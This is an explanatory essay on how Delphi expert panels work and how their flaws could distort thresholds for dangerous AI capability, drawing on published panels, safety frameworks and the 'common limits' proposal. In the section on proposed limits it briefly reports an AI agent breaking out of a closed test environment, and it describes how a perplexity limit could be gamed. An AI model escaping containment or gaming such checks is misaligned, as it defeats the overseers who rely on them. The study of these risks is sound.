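# How Delphi panels go wrong when experts set danger thresholds for AI

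## What a Delphi panel is and what an AI danger threshold is

A Delphi panel is a group of experts who answer the same questions anonymously in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The panelists usually don't meet. A facilitator, in practice a small team, chooses the panelists, writes the questions, prepares the summaries and reports the result. Governments, companies and medical researchers use the method when they need a number or a ranking to make a decision and can't get one from the available data.

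An AI danger threshold is a limit, set in advance, that requires a developer to add safeguards or stop once an AI system crosses it. Setting one for the most advanced systems takes judgement because there are few past accidents to count, and a Delphi panel is one established way to gather judgement. Such panels have already estimated the risks of advanced AI, in one study with 272 experts. They could also decide how capable a model may become before it counts as too dangerous, and any fault in the method would then affect the threshold. Researchers have documented many such faults in health, forecasting and technology assessment. No study has yet measured them in a panel that set a binding AI threshold, so their effect there can only be inferred.

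### How the method works

The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that did much of its early work for the US Air Force. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published the classic account, *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts*, in 1963. They had asked specialists to take the position of a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Nobody could look up the answer or run the experiment. RAND had people who each knew part of the problem, and it needed to combine their knowledge without a face-to-face discussion, which the most senior or most stubborn might dominate.

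Medicine later adopted the method, often for questions about what people ought to do. For example, Delphi panels are one way researchers agree on a core outcome set, the minimum list of results that every trial of a given condition should measure. *The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017) counts 227 core outcome sets published up to the end of 2014 and reports great variability in how their developers worked and whom they included. This use is close to threshold-setting because the panel's answer becomes a standard for people who weren't on it.

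Suppose a government convenes a Delphi panel to find out what score on a test of dangerous ability, marked from 0 to 100, should lead a developer to hold back an AI model. The facilitator first decides what counts as expertise and recruits ten people. They might be machine-learning researchers, specialists in biological weapons, or engineers who have worked under safety rules in another industry.

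In the first round, some facilitators ask a broad question and build the later questionnaire from the replies, while others ask for numbers at once. In this example, each expert works alone, names the score at which a developer should hold the model back, and gives a reason. The ten answers are 30, 40, 40, 50, 50, 60, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The expert who names 30 wants a strict threshold, one that triggers safeguards at a low level of ability, while the expert who names 90 wants a lax one.

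The facilitator now prepares the feedback, which may contain the group's numbers, its reasons, or both. The median is 55, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, and the middle half of the answers runs from 40 to 70. A fuller summary would add the experts' arguments without their names. Perhaps the expert who answered 30 wrote that the test understates what a model can do with better tools, and the expert who answered 90 wrote that even if a model scores high, an attacker still faces months of difficult laboratory work.

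In the next round, the experts answer again and may keep or change their answers. Facilitators often ask people whose answers are far from the middle to explain them, so that the whole panel can see arguments only one person had thought of. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing, the planned number of rounds runs out, or the panel meets its consensus rule, the test for whether it has agreed. Suppose the rule here requires 75% of the experts to be within 10 points of the median. Only four of the ten are (the two at 50 and the two at 60), so the facilitator sends out another round.

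The last step is the report. A full report gives the final median, the spread, the consensus rule and whether the panel met it, the number of experts who stayed to the end, and the reasons of those who still disagreed. If a minister receives only the median of 55, he or she can't tell that some experts answered 30 or 90.

Each feature of this design addresses a known problem with committees. Anonymity keeps rank and reputation out of the exchange and lets people change their minds without losing face. Repeated rounds let panelists use considerations they had missed. The facilitator controls the feedback so that panelists see the relevant arguments without the digressions, alliances and dominant speakers of a meeting. The statistical summary counts every answer toward the result and lets the group report a number without implying that all its members agree with it. The design also gives the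 facilitator a lot of power, since panelists learn about each other only what the facilitator passes on.

### Capability, risk and tolerance

"Threshold" covers several different things in AI policy, and a panel's task depends on which one it has to set. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, separate them by what they measure. ("Frontier" is the field's word for the most capable general-purpose systems.)

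A risk threshold states a probability and a size of harm beyond which a system counts as too dangerous. Older industries have them. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

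A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI system's developer must add safeguards or halt. One example is OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model at this level as able, with the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The description doesn't give a probability of harm or a number of victims.

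Risk tolerance is how much risk a person, company or society is willing to accept. Koessler and colleagues list "risk tolerances" as another name for risk thresholds, but it helps to distinguish the attitude from the number that expresses it. For example, American oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter thresholds for risks to schools, hospitals and prisons. An explosion would be just as deadly elsewhere, so the stricter thresholds express a lower tolerance for harm to especially vulnerable people. How much AI risk to accept is also a value judgement, and people disagree about it.

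Regulators ultimately care about risk, but rules can be written about capability because it is easier to measure. Evaluators can test what a model is able to do, whereas current estimates of AI risk are, in the judgment of Koessler and colleagues, too unreliable to base a decision on. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. Analysts connect the two kinds of threshold with a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI model's abilities to harm. They use it to find the level of ability at which risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back under.

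Suppose, using made-up figures, that a regulator will accept at most 0.001 extra successful attacks a year from a given model, or one in a thousand years, and analysts expect 20 groups a year to try. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than 0.001 ÷ 20 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. The analysts next look for the test score at which a model would give that much help. If their evidence points to 55, that score becomes the capability threshold and is used in place of the risk threshold. If the analysts expected 40 groups instead of 20, the permitted increase would halve to 1 in 40,000. A less able model would already give that much help, so the capability threshold would have to drop below 55.

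A single score therefore combines several judgments, and readers can't tell from the score alone why an expert chose it. On the invented panel, an expert who says 40 may think that there are many attackers, or that models with that score are already very helpful to them. Or the expert may agree on every fact with a colleague who says 70, but accept less harm.

Koessler and colleagues also give arguments against risk thresholds. AI risk is extremely hard to estimate, and a company that must stay under a number has an incentive to produce low estimates. But a limit set beforehand makes it harder for a company to justify accepting whatever risk its newest model carries. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform the choice of capability thresholds without dictating it.

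Compute thresholds, a third kind, are even less directly tied to harm. They count the calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk and places heavier duties on their providers. Koessler and colleagues call training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter to pick out models to examine more closely.

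### Who sets the thresholds now

Danger thresholds for AI are mostly set by the companies that build the models. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. Developers do this in documents called safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these frameworks specify in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training create and deploy biological or chemical weapons. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a summary of expert discussions at a later summit, names Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic among the companies with published frameworks.

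Companies often revise their own threshold documents. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework". It released version 3.0 in February 2026, and by 8 July Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was in effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and AI that helps develop novel biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's counterpart is its Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework in August after its model Astra came close to the Critical cybersecurity level. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met that level, the first of its models to do so.

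Developers also decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, which can take as much judgement as setting one. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) traced this threshold through the company's filings with the US securities regulator. Anthropic first wrote that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November 2026 it wrote that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the safety documentation for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold and called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, since one concerns a single model and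 the other the direction of the company's research. But the judgement about the company's research is a forecast made by the same company that the threshold binds.

Governments have so far done less. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, because the question is how much risk a society will bear. Participants whose views the OECD summarised also thought that setting thresholds involved many value judgements, and wanted governments, civil society, academics and the public to take part. They also warned against groupthink about which dangers matter. The OECD had by then run an expert survey and a public consultation on thresholds, and it listed how AI experts and outsiders could build consensus on them as an open question.

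A Delphi panel could be used at several points in this chain. It could estimate quantities missing from a risk model, such as how many groups would attempt an attack in a year. It could name the capability threshold directly, as the ten invented experts do, or judge from test results whether a particular model has crossed one. A government could also ask it how much risk is acceptable, but the experts' technical knowledge gives them no special standing on that question.

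### The limits proposed in late 2026

The most prominent open case is a proposed limit that several companies would share. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" on AI development. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which developers would commit not to cross a limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's practice of monitoring the reasoning that models write out.

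On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out their two principles. The first is that limits on how capable superintelligence may be relative to people can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that a developer should have to show that enough safeguards are in place before moving past each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman want the same rules for all labs so that cautious labs do not fall behind. They report that in September, after an AI agent had broken out of a closed test environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models and lost ground to competitors as a result.

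They use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Raising the base of the logarithm to that power gives the perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and one that always gave it a quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability sets a minimum perplexity. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but writes that he does not know what they will be.

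Companies are hard to compare on this scale because their models split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. For example, suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1 in 16. The first treats the word as one token, so its perplexity is 16. The second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1 in 4, so its perplexity is 4. The second model looks much closer to the limit, even though both predict the word equally well. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could solve this fairly easily with a shared set of test texts.

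They worry more about gaming. A company could build an extremely capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model's perplexity would then become infinite at the first Z in the test text, making it appear far from the limit. Auditors would catch a trick this crude, but they might miss a subtler one. A limit might also let companies accumulate better training methods and use them all at once when it loosened. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the proposal if a reasonable third party adjudicated it, but Pachocki doesn't name one.

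Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss figures, offered to work on shared measures, and called loss an excellent research tool. He was less satisfied with it as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It doesn't measure what the model gains in the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve scientific problems and write code, among other things. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports two problems that Anthropic sees in a limit on the first stage: companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which is hard to keep safe in its own way, and they could use the time to find better training methods. Lorica gives the example of two OpenAI models,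 GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, so a limit on loss alone would treat them almost alike.

Even a well-run panel could not fix a measure that fails to capture the danger. If the companies agree on a measure, someone still has to choose the number that serves as the limit. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs keep to it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. Altman and Brockman tie this limit to whether people can still monitor what models do. Experts could reasonably estimate the level of capability at which monitoring starts to fail, and a Delphi panel could collect their estimates. But they leave society to decide the separate question of how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. If a facilitator asked ten experts for "the right limit",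 each expert's number would mix an estimate of when monitoring fails with a judgment about how far superintelligence should go.

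## Delphi panels that have judged AI risk

The panel of 272 experts estimated how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk would do over five years. Two much smaller panels of cybersecurity specialists estimated how far an AI model of a given ability would help an attacker. None of the three panels set a limit, but the two small ones came closer because they linked a test result to an amount of risk.

### The 272-expert panel

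*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study that ran online in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. The core team of five works at MIT and the University of Queensland. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design, but the team states that the bank did not influence data collection, analysis or reporting.

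The team emailed people from its own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, put a self-nomination form online, and approached people through professional networks. It could track responses only for the emails and nominations, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. Nobody knows how many people saw the open form and ignored it. If all 163 are among the 272 panelists, the other 109 (40%) came through the form and the networks.

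Panellists needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk, and 228 of the 272 had both. The panel covered 37 countries, but of the 211 people in the published breakdown by region, 91 were from North America, 76 from Europe, 17 from Asia and 2 from Africa. Of the 227 in the breakdown by employer, 102 worked at universities, 54 at other research organisations, 12 in governments and 9 at frontier AI companies, so people with direct knowledge of unreleased models were a small part of the panel.

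Panelists said which of the 24 risks they knew about and rated only those. The number of raters per risk ranged from 34 (for environmental harm) to 163 (for lack of transparency), so no severity estimate comes from all 272 panelists. The published counts imply that the average panelist claimed expertise in about eight risks.

For each risk, panelists spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was by 2030. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risk, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce it. Panelists also rated, on five-point scales, how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors of the economy were to the risk, and how responsible each kind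 of actor was for dealing with it. Each risk required 38 entries, so someone who rated eight risks in full made about 300.

In the second and third rounds, panelists saw histograms of the group's answers and the other experts' comments without names, with a summary above the comments. In the team's published example, about AI systems that pursue their own goals, an AI model wrote the summary, and panelists could open the 12 comments underneath. The team also pre-filled each panelist's earlier answers. With 300 entries, this saved panelists work, but an unchanged answer might mean either that a panelist had reconsidered it and kept it or that they had clicked past it.

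The team published some of the panelists' comments, which include both changes of mind and refusals to change. One panelist raised the education sector from "minimally" to "highly vulnerable" to risks from interacting AI agents, and credited the other experts' comments. Another rated every kind of actor as at least highly vulnerable to false information and kept that rating, while granting that it might not be the consensus. The team chose these excerpts to illustrate the reasoning, so they don't show how common either response was. Saeri and colleagues give no round-by-round figures in the paper, so readers can't tell from it how far the answers moved or converged, though someone could work this out from the data the team has posted publicly. Of the 272 panelists, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

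### What the panel concluded

Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it was still above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Panelists claiming expertise | Probability of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
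|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

The order of these five means little because their average severity ratings range only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5. The top two also overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers the harm that abilities such as deception or weapons design could cause through misuse, accident or a system's own goals. An AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both.

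The intervals in the table describe how much the average might change with a different sample of similar panelists, not how far individual panelists disagreed. Saeri and colleagues write that most experts' expected harm clustered around the middle level, but that the experts diverged sharply on how much probability to give the worst level, catastrophe.

They applied no consensus rule to these probabilities. For the five-point ratings, they counted the panel as agreeing if at least 90% of the answers lay within one point of the median and more than 60% (according to the main text) or 50% (according to the supplement) lay exactly on it. The panel agreed in 81% of the cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable" and in 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". This contrast is stronger than it looks, because three of the five possible answers lie within one point of the middle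 of the scale and only two lie within one point of the end.

For most risks, the panel judged that AI users and the wider public were the most vulnerable, and that developers of general-purpose models, governments, regulators and standards bodies were the most responsible. It considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. Each panelist could also name up to three risks that worried them most, including risks outside their expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%.

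### What the 10% figure means

The word "catastrophic" covered harms as different as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, the collapse of democracy worldwide, and a global loss of privacy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be equally bad and that panelists may have concentrated on whichever was easiest to quantify. They had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion during a pilot with six experts, because some risks already cost more than that every year.

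One panelist wrote that losses from scams were already far above "the catastrophic $20B level", apparently having divided $100 billion by the five years in question. On that reading, ordinary fraud could add up to a catastrophe without any single disaster. Another panelist might enter the same percentage with a pandemic in mind, so an average of 20% can't be read as a 20% chance of a million deaths.

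Saeri and colleagues used 10% as a descriptive reference level for comparing the 24 risks, "not an objective threshold", and warned that small changes in the definitions of harm could move a risk across it. Chance could also move a risk across that level. The interval for false information, for example, includes 10%.

In their discussion, though, they compare the results with limits from other fields. They write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% probability of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, which would likely trigger mandatory safeguards. They cite two sets of American guidelines, one on dam safety from the Bureau of Reclamation and one from the Army Corps of Engineers. In the paper's conclusion, they write "most" frameworks instead of "many". The project's public web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also uses "most" and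 omits "likely".

The facilitators chose the 10% line and made the comparison with tolerable limits themselves, without asking panelists how much risk they would accept. The comparison is reasonable, since 10% over five years is about 2% a year, and it's hard to imagine a safety regulator accepting a 2% yearly chance of a million deaths. But it works only if the panel's probabilities are about right and refer to that kind of harm. Saeri and colleagues describe the probabilities as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. They add that their panelists are specialists without a track record in forecasting, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. They also note that forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition of catastrophe have produced far lower figures.

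The panelists also had no estimate of what would happen without AI. Slattery (2026), a member of the core team, announced the results in a forum post, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*. A reader asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered every source of harm, and suggested that if they wouldn't, AI might only have become associated with the risks rather than increased them. During the study, a panelist had similarly asked whether "harm" meant all harm or only the difference from a world without AI. Someone setting an AI threshold needs to know the difference, because limiting AI models can only prevent the harm they add.

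### From a benchmark task to a risk estimate

In the cybersecurity panels, the experts did start from a world without AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot workshop in which the research organisation SaferAI tried to turn scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, into probabilities of real harm. Cybench consists of 40 exercises from hacking competitions. The time the fastest human team took to solve each exercise is a rough measure of its difficulty.

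In the scenario, a criminal group sends targeted fake emails to a company in the S&P 500, installs malicious software (malware) on its systems and steals data or money. The researchers divided the scenario into six steps and asked about only one, whether the group succeeds in developing and deploying the malware. They told the experts that the probability without AI was 25%, an estimate by professional forecasters in another study. Then they presented five Cybench exercises in order of difficulty. For each exercise, the experts estimated the group's probability of success with a model that could solve it but nothing harder.

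The two-hour video workshop followed the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi in which experts investigate, discuss and estimate again. Their answers are then combined mathematically, so they don't have to agree. For each exercise, experts had seven and a half minutes to read a description and enter a first estimate, five minutes to compare and discuss their estimates, and two and a half minutes to revise. Because they talked to each other, they weren't anonymous, as they would be in a classic Delphi panel.

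Eleven of the 20 invited experts accepted, but two of them couldn't attend and two left after the first hour. The other seven answered everything, and the researchers removed the answers of two who had misunderstood the question. For the three hardest exercises, that left estimates from five people, three in one discussion group and two in the other. The researchers published the individual estimates, so readers can see what happened in each group.

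| Fastest human time on the hardest exercise the model can solve | Group A, before discussion | Group A, after | Group B, before discussion | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 27–35% | 28–29% | 25–75% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–55% | 35–45% | 25.1–30% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 30–50% | 32–45% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 40–60% | 55–60% | 32–35% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 65–75% | 70–75% | 37–38% | 38% |

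Estimates within each group mostly drew together after discussion, but the groups' averages differed by about one point for the easiest exercise and about 34 points for the hardest. Murray and colleagues attribute this to different reasoning in the groups' discussions. Members of Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that could solve hard technical problems would help them greatly. Members of Group B thought that competition exercises are isolated puzzles, that making real malware is messier, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

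By the last exercise, the two groups were far apart even before they discussed it. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had led him or her to think more about whether the exercise resembled a real network and less about whether it was hard. A good argument may have persuaded people, or each group may have settled into whichever view was voiced first. The workshop gives no way to tell. The groups had only three and two members, so they may also have differed from the start.

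Suppose a regulator ruled that no model may raise the attackers' probability of success to 50%. Group A's average passes that limit at the four-hour exercise, reaching 58%, while Group B's never passes it. The average of all five experts is 48% at the four-hour exercise and 58% at the hardest one. The same risk threshold would therefore lead to a strict capability threshold if the regulator used Group A's estimates, a laxer one if it used the whole panel's, and none within the range of exercises the experts saw if it used Group B's.

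The researchers' summary is that the AI models of the time raised the probability from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to between 40% and 65%. They list several reasons for caution besides the small number of experts. Some participants felt pulled to raise their estimate each time because the exercises came in order of difficulty. Participants had little time to think. They also kept asking about details the scenario left out, such as how well the company defended itself, how long the attackers had, and whether the model could solve the exercise every time or only once.

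Solving time was also an imperfect measure of difficulty. One member of Group A gave 45% for the 42-minute exercise and then 40% for the two-hour one, which they thought was more tedious but needed less creativity. Murray and colleagues concluded that more exercises of this kind wouldn't help much. They recommend tests that come closer to the real danger, such as experiments that measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help.

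### Estimating the cost of a whole attack

SaferAI's next study covered the whole attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, for attacks ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a state. Each model estimates the expected damage per year as a product:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack

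To estimate the probability of success, the researchers divided an attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so they multiplied the probabilities of the steps, each estimated on the assumption that the step before it had worked. They first filled in the model for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help, using past incidents, official and industry data, and expert review. Then they asked how each number would change with increasingly capable AI models, as measured by Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws.

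Small disagreements grow quickly in a product like this. Take 100 attackers who each try ten times a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is 100 × 10 × 0.02 × $1 million = $20 million a year. An expert who thinks a certain AI model would raise each of the four factors by half arrives at about $101 million. One who thinks it would double each factor arrives at $320 million. They differ by a third on every factor and by a factor of three on the result. (All these figures are invented.)

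The human panel worked on one of the nine scenarios, in which a moderately skilled group attacks a small business, steals data, locks the company's systems and demands a ransom. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. The specialists made estimates on their own, met online for a discussion led by forecasters with strong records, and then estimated again on their own. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model playing the part of experts.

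With ten factors and five levels of AI ability for each, every expert had to make about 50 estimates per round. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them, and a written reason, so each expert gave about 200 numbers per round. The researchers report that the process takes weeks or months, which is why they tried simulated experts. The delay would matter for a threshold because the models change in the meantime. In the tests cited for the earlier workshop, the best models reliably solved most Cybench exercises that had taken people up to 32 minutes, but few that had taken longer. Later in 2025, a newer model solved 55% of the whole set.

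To combine the answers, the researchers turned each expert's guess and range into a probability distribution. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. Because all the values in one draw came from the same expert, one expert's high estimate of the number of attackers wasn't paired with another's low estimate of the damage. The result is a range of possible annual losses that includes both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among them.

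The nine experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI model became more capable. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly arithmetic, since a probability can't exceed 1 but a number of attackers has no such limit. Either way, the disagreement is a problem for anyone setting a threshold, because limits are meant for the most capable models. The human panel's combined distribution was so lopsided that its mean lay above the middle half of the values, which means a few very high estimates had a large effect on the expected damage.

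The researchers also checked whether experts were less certain when their estimates were far from the group's. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of the expert's best guesses from the group's average. An expert who gave wider ranges for guesses further from the average would score close to 1. The nine experts scored between 0.08 and 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some were about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed. They could still be right, since nobody knows the true values and the whole group could be mistaken.

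A few answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline for a world without AI, which would mean that the model hindered the attackers. The researchers suspect that this expert overlooked the baseline. Another expert gave the same estimate for one factor at every level of AI ability.

Murray and colleagues hope regulators will eventually use such models to define risk thresholds as an amount of expected harm, which they consider a more concrete basis for consensus than a capability threshold. But they call their results illustrative and recommend against using the exact figures to make decisions for now.

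## How group feedback pulls experts toward the majority

When panelists change their answers after seeing the group's, the effect on a threshold depends on who changes and why. The group's answer should improve if the least knowledgeable panelists revise theirs and the most knowledgeable don't. But if panelists change their answers only because most of the panel disagrees with them, the answers converge and look more trustworthy even though nobody has learned anything about AI.

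### Why feedback ought to help

The optimistic theory of group feedback goes back to RAND's Norman Dalkey, and Parenté and Anderson-Parenté restated it in 1987. They expected less knowledgeable panelists to think about the feedback and move closer to the median, and more knowledgeable ones to keep their answers. The facilitator then wouldn't need to identify the real experts, because they would gain influence by not moving.

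Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, use a model from the 1970s that shows how this works. Each person's new answer is a weighted average of his or her old answer and other people's. If everyone looks only at the group's mean, the model becomes:

new answer = w × own old answer + (1 − w) × group mean

The weight w is how much a person trusts their own answer. If everyone has the same w, the mean stays where it is, because the people above it come down by as much in total as the people below it go up. If some people have a higher w, the mean moves toward their answers. A stubborn panelist therefore has more influence than a flexible one, even if neither speaks. The theory works if people who know more have a higher w.

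The ten invented experts answered 30, 40, 40, 50, 50, 60, 60, 70, 80 and 90. Suppose the right threshold is 40, and the three experts with the lowest answers know this field best and don't move, while the other seven go halfway to the median of 55. The mean falls from 57 to about 53, which is closer to 40. But the median stays at 55, because experts who go only part of the way to it never cross it, which leaves five answers on each side. (The median of an even-numbered panel can shift slightly if the two middle answers move by different amounts.) The median won't move much unless someone is persuaded to cross it, and knowing that the median is 55 gives an expert no reason to do so.

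There is decent evidence that people behave as the theory predicts. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the Delphi experiments in 1999 and reported that the more expert panelists were less inclined to change their answers. They also found that Delphi groups mostly beat both ordinary meetings and the pooled answers of people who had worked alone. In a 2017 experiment by Becker and Brackbill, participants saw only each other's numbers. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the more accurate participants revised less and the group's average moved toward them. *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations* reports a correlation of 0.66 between how wrong clinicians were at first and how much they revised, and *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* reports the same tendency for diagnoses.

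In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) tested Parenté and Anderson-Parenté's version directly. They asked students 16 questions with known answers, such as what percentage of Americans have a pet. In groups of eight to ten, the students estimated alone, saw each other's estimates and confidence ratings, chatted online for 90 seconds and estimated again. Students whose first estimates were the most accurate in their groups changed less than the others on 12 of the 16 questions, and those whose first estimates were the least accurate changed more on all 16.

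The exceptions were the pet question and one about how many Americans paid no income tax, where the best students changed more than the rest. Most students were far off on both, with a median error of 23 percentage points for pets, where the right answer was 63%, and at least 30 points for taxes. Discussion didn't improve the answers to either question. When most of a group is that wrong, its most accurate member is probably at one edge of the range and has the furthest to move to reach the middle. Nobody can look up the right danger threshold for an AI model, so a facilitator can't tell whether the best-informed panelists are near the middle, where feedback doesn't move them, or at the edge.

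### When the wrong people hold firm

Gürçay and colleagues cite studies in which confidence was only weakly linked to accuracy, along with evidence that less confident people are more likely to seek advice and change their minds. A hesitant specialist may therefore defer to a confident generalist.

People also hold firm because they have something at stake. *Policy experts' propensity to change their opinion along Delphi rounds* (Makkonen, Hujala and Uusivuori, 2016) reports on a panel on farm and forestry policy reforms whose members saw both numbers and arguments between rounds. The majority's position prompted people to change their minds, while those who responded to the arguments in extreme terms kept their opinions. On farm policy, interest group representatives were more persistent than officials, researchers and people from non-governmental organisations. Age, gender and education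 didn't explain who changed.

An AI panel could easily include such people. Suppose that the experts who answered 80 and 90 work for a developer and never move, while the other eight go halfway to the group's mean each time they see it. The mean rises from 57 to about 60 after one revision and 62 after two. With enough rounds, the other eight would approach 85. If the facilitator shows and reports the median instead, it stays at 55. But it would also stay at 55 if those two were the only panelists who had seen the relevant evidence.

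Panelists may also count how many people are on each side and pay little attention to their reasons. In 1975 Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer tested this by showing participants false feedback. A made-up group answer contains no information about the question, so moving toward it can bring someone closer to the truth only by luck. *Consensus in the Delphi method* (Barrios, Guilera and colleagues, 2020) lists that experiment among several in which people tended to follow the majority. It also cites a 2011 study by Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues, in which panelists who changed their minds were more likely to move toward the majority than away from it.

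Reasons seem to influence people less than statistics do. Rowe and Wright found in 1996 that panelists changed their answers less when they received reasons than when they received statistics such as the median. In a later randomised comparison by Meijering and Tobi, people who saw only reasons changed their answers about as much as people who saw both reasons and statistics, but they ended up agreeing less. A facilitator who needs a consensus by a deadline therefore has a motive to send statistics. Leaving out the reasons could make the results less accurate, since Best found in a 1974 experiment that a Delphi group did better with both than with statistics alone.

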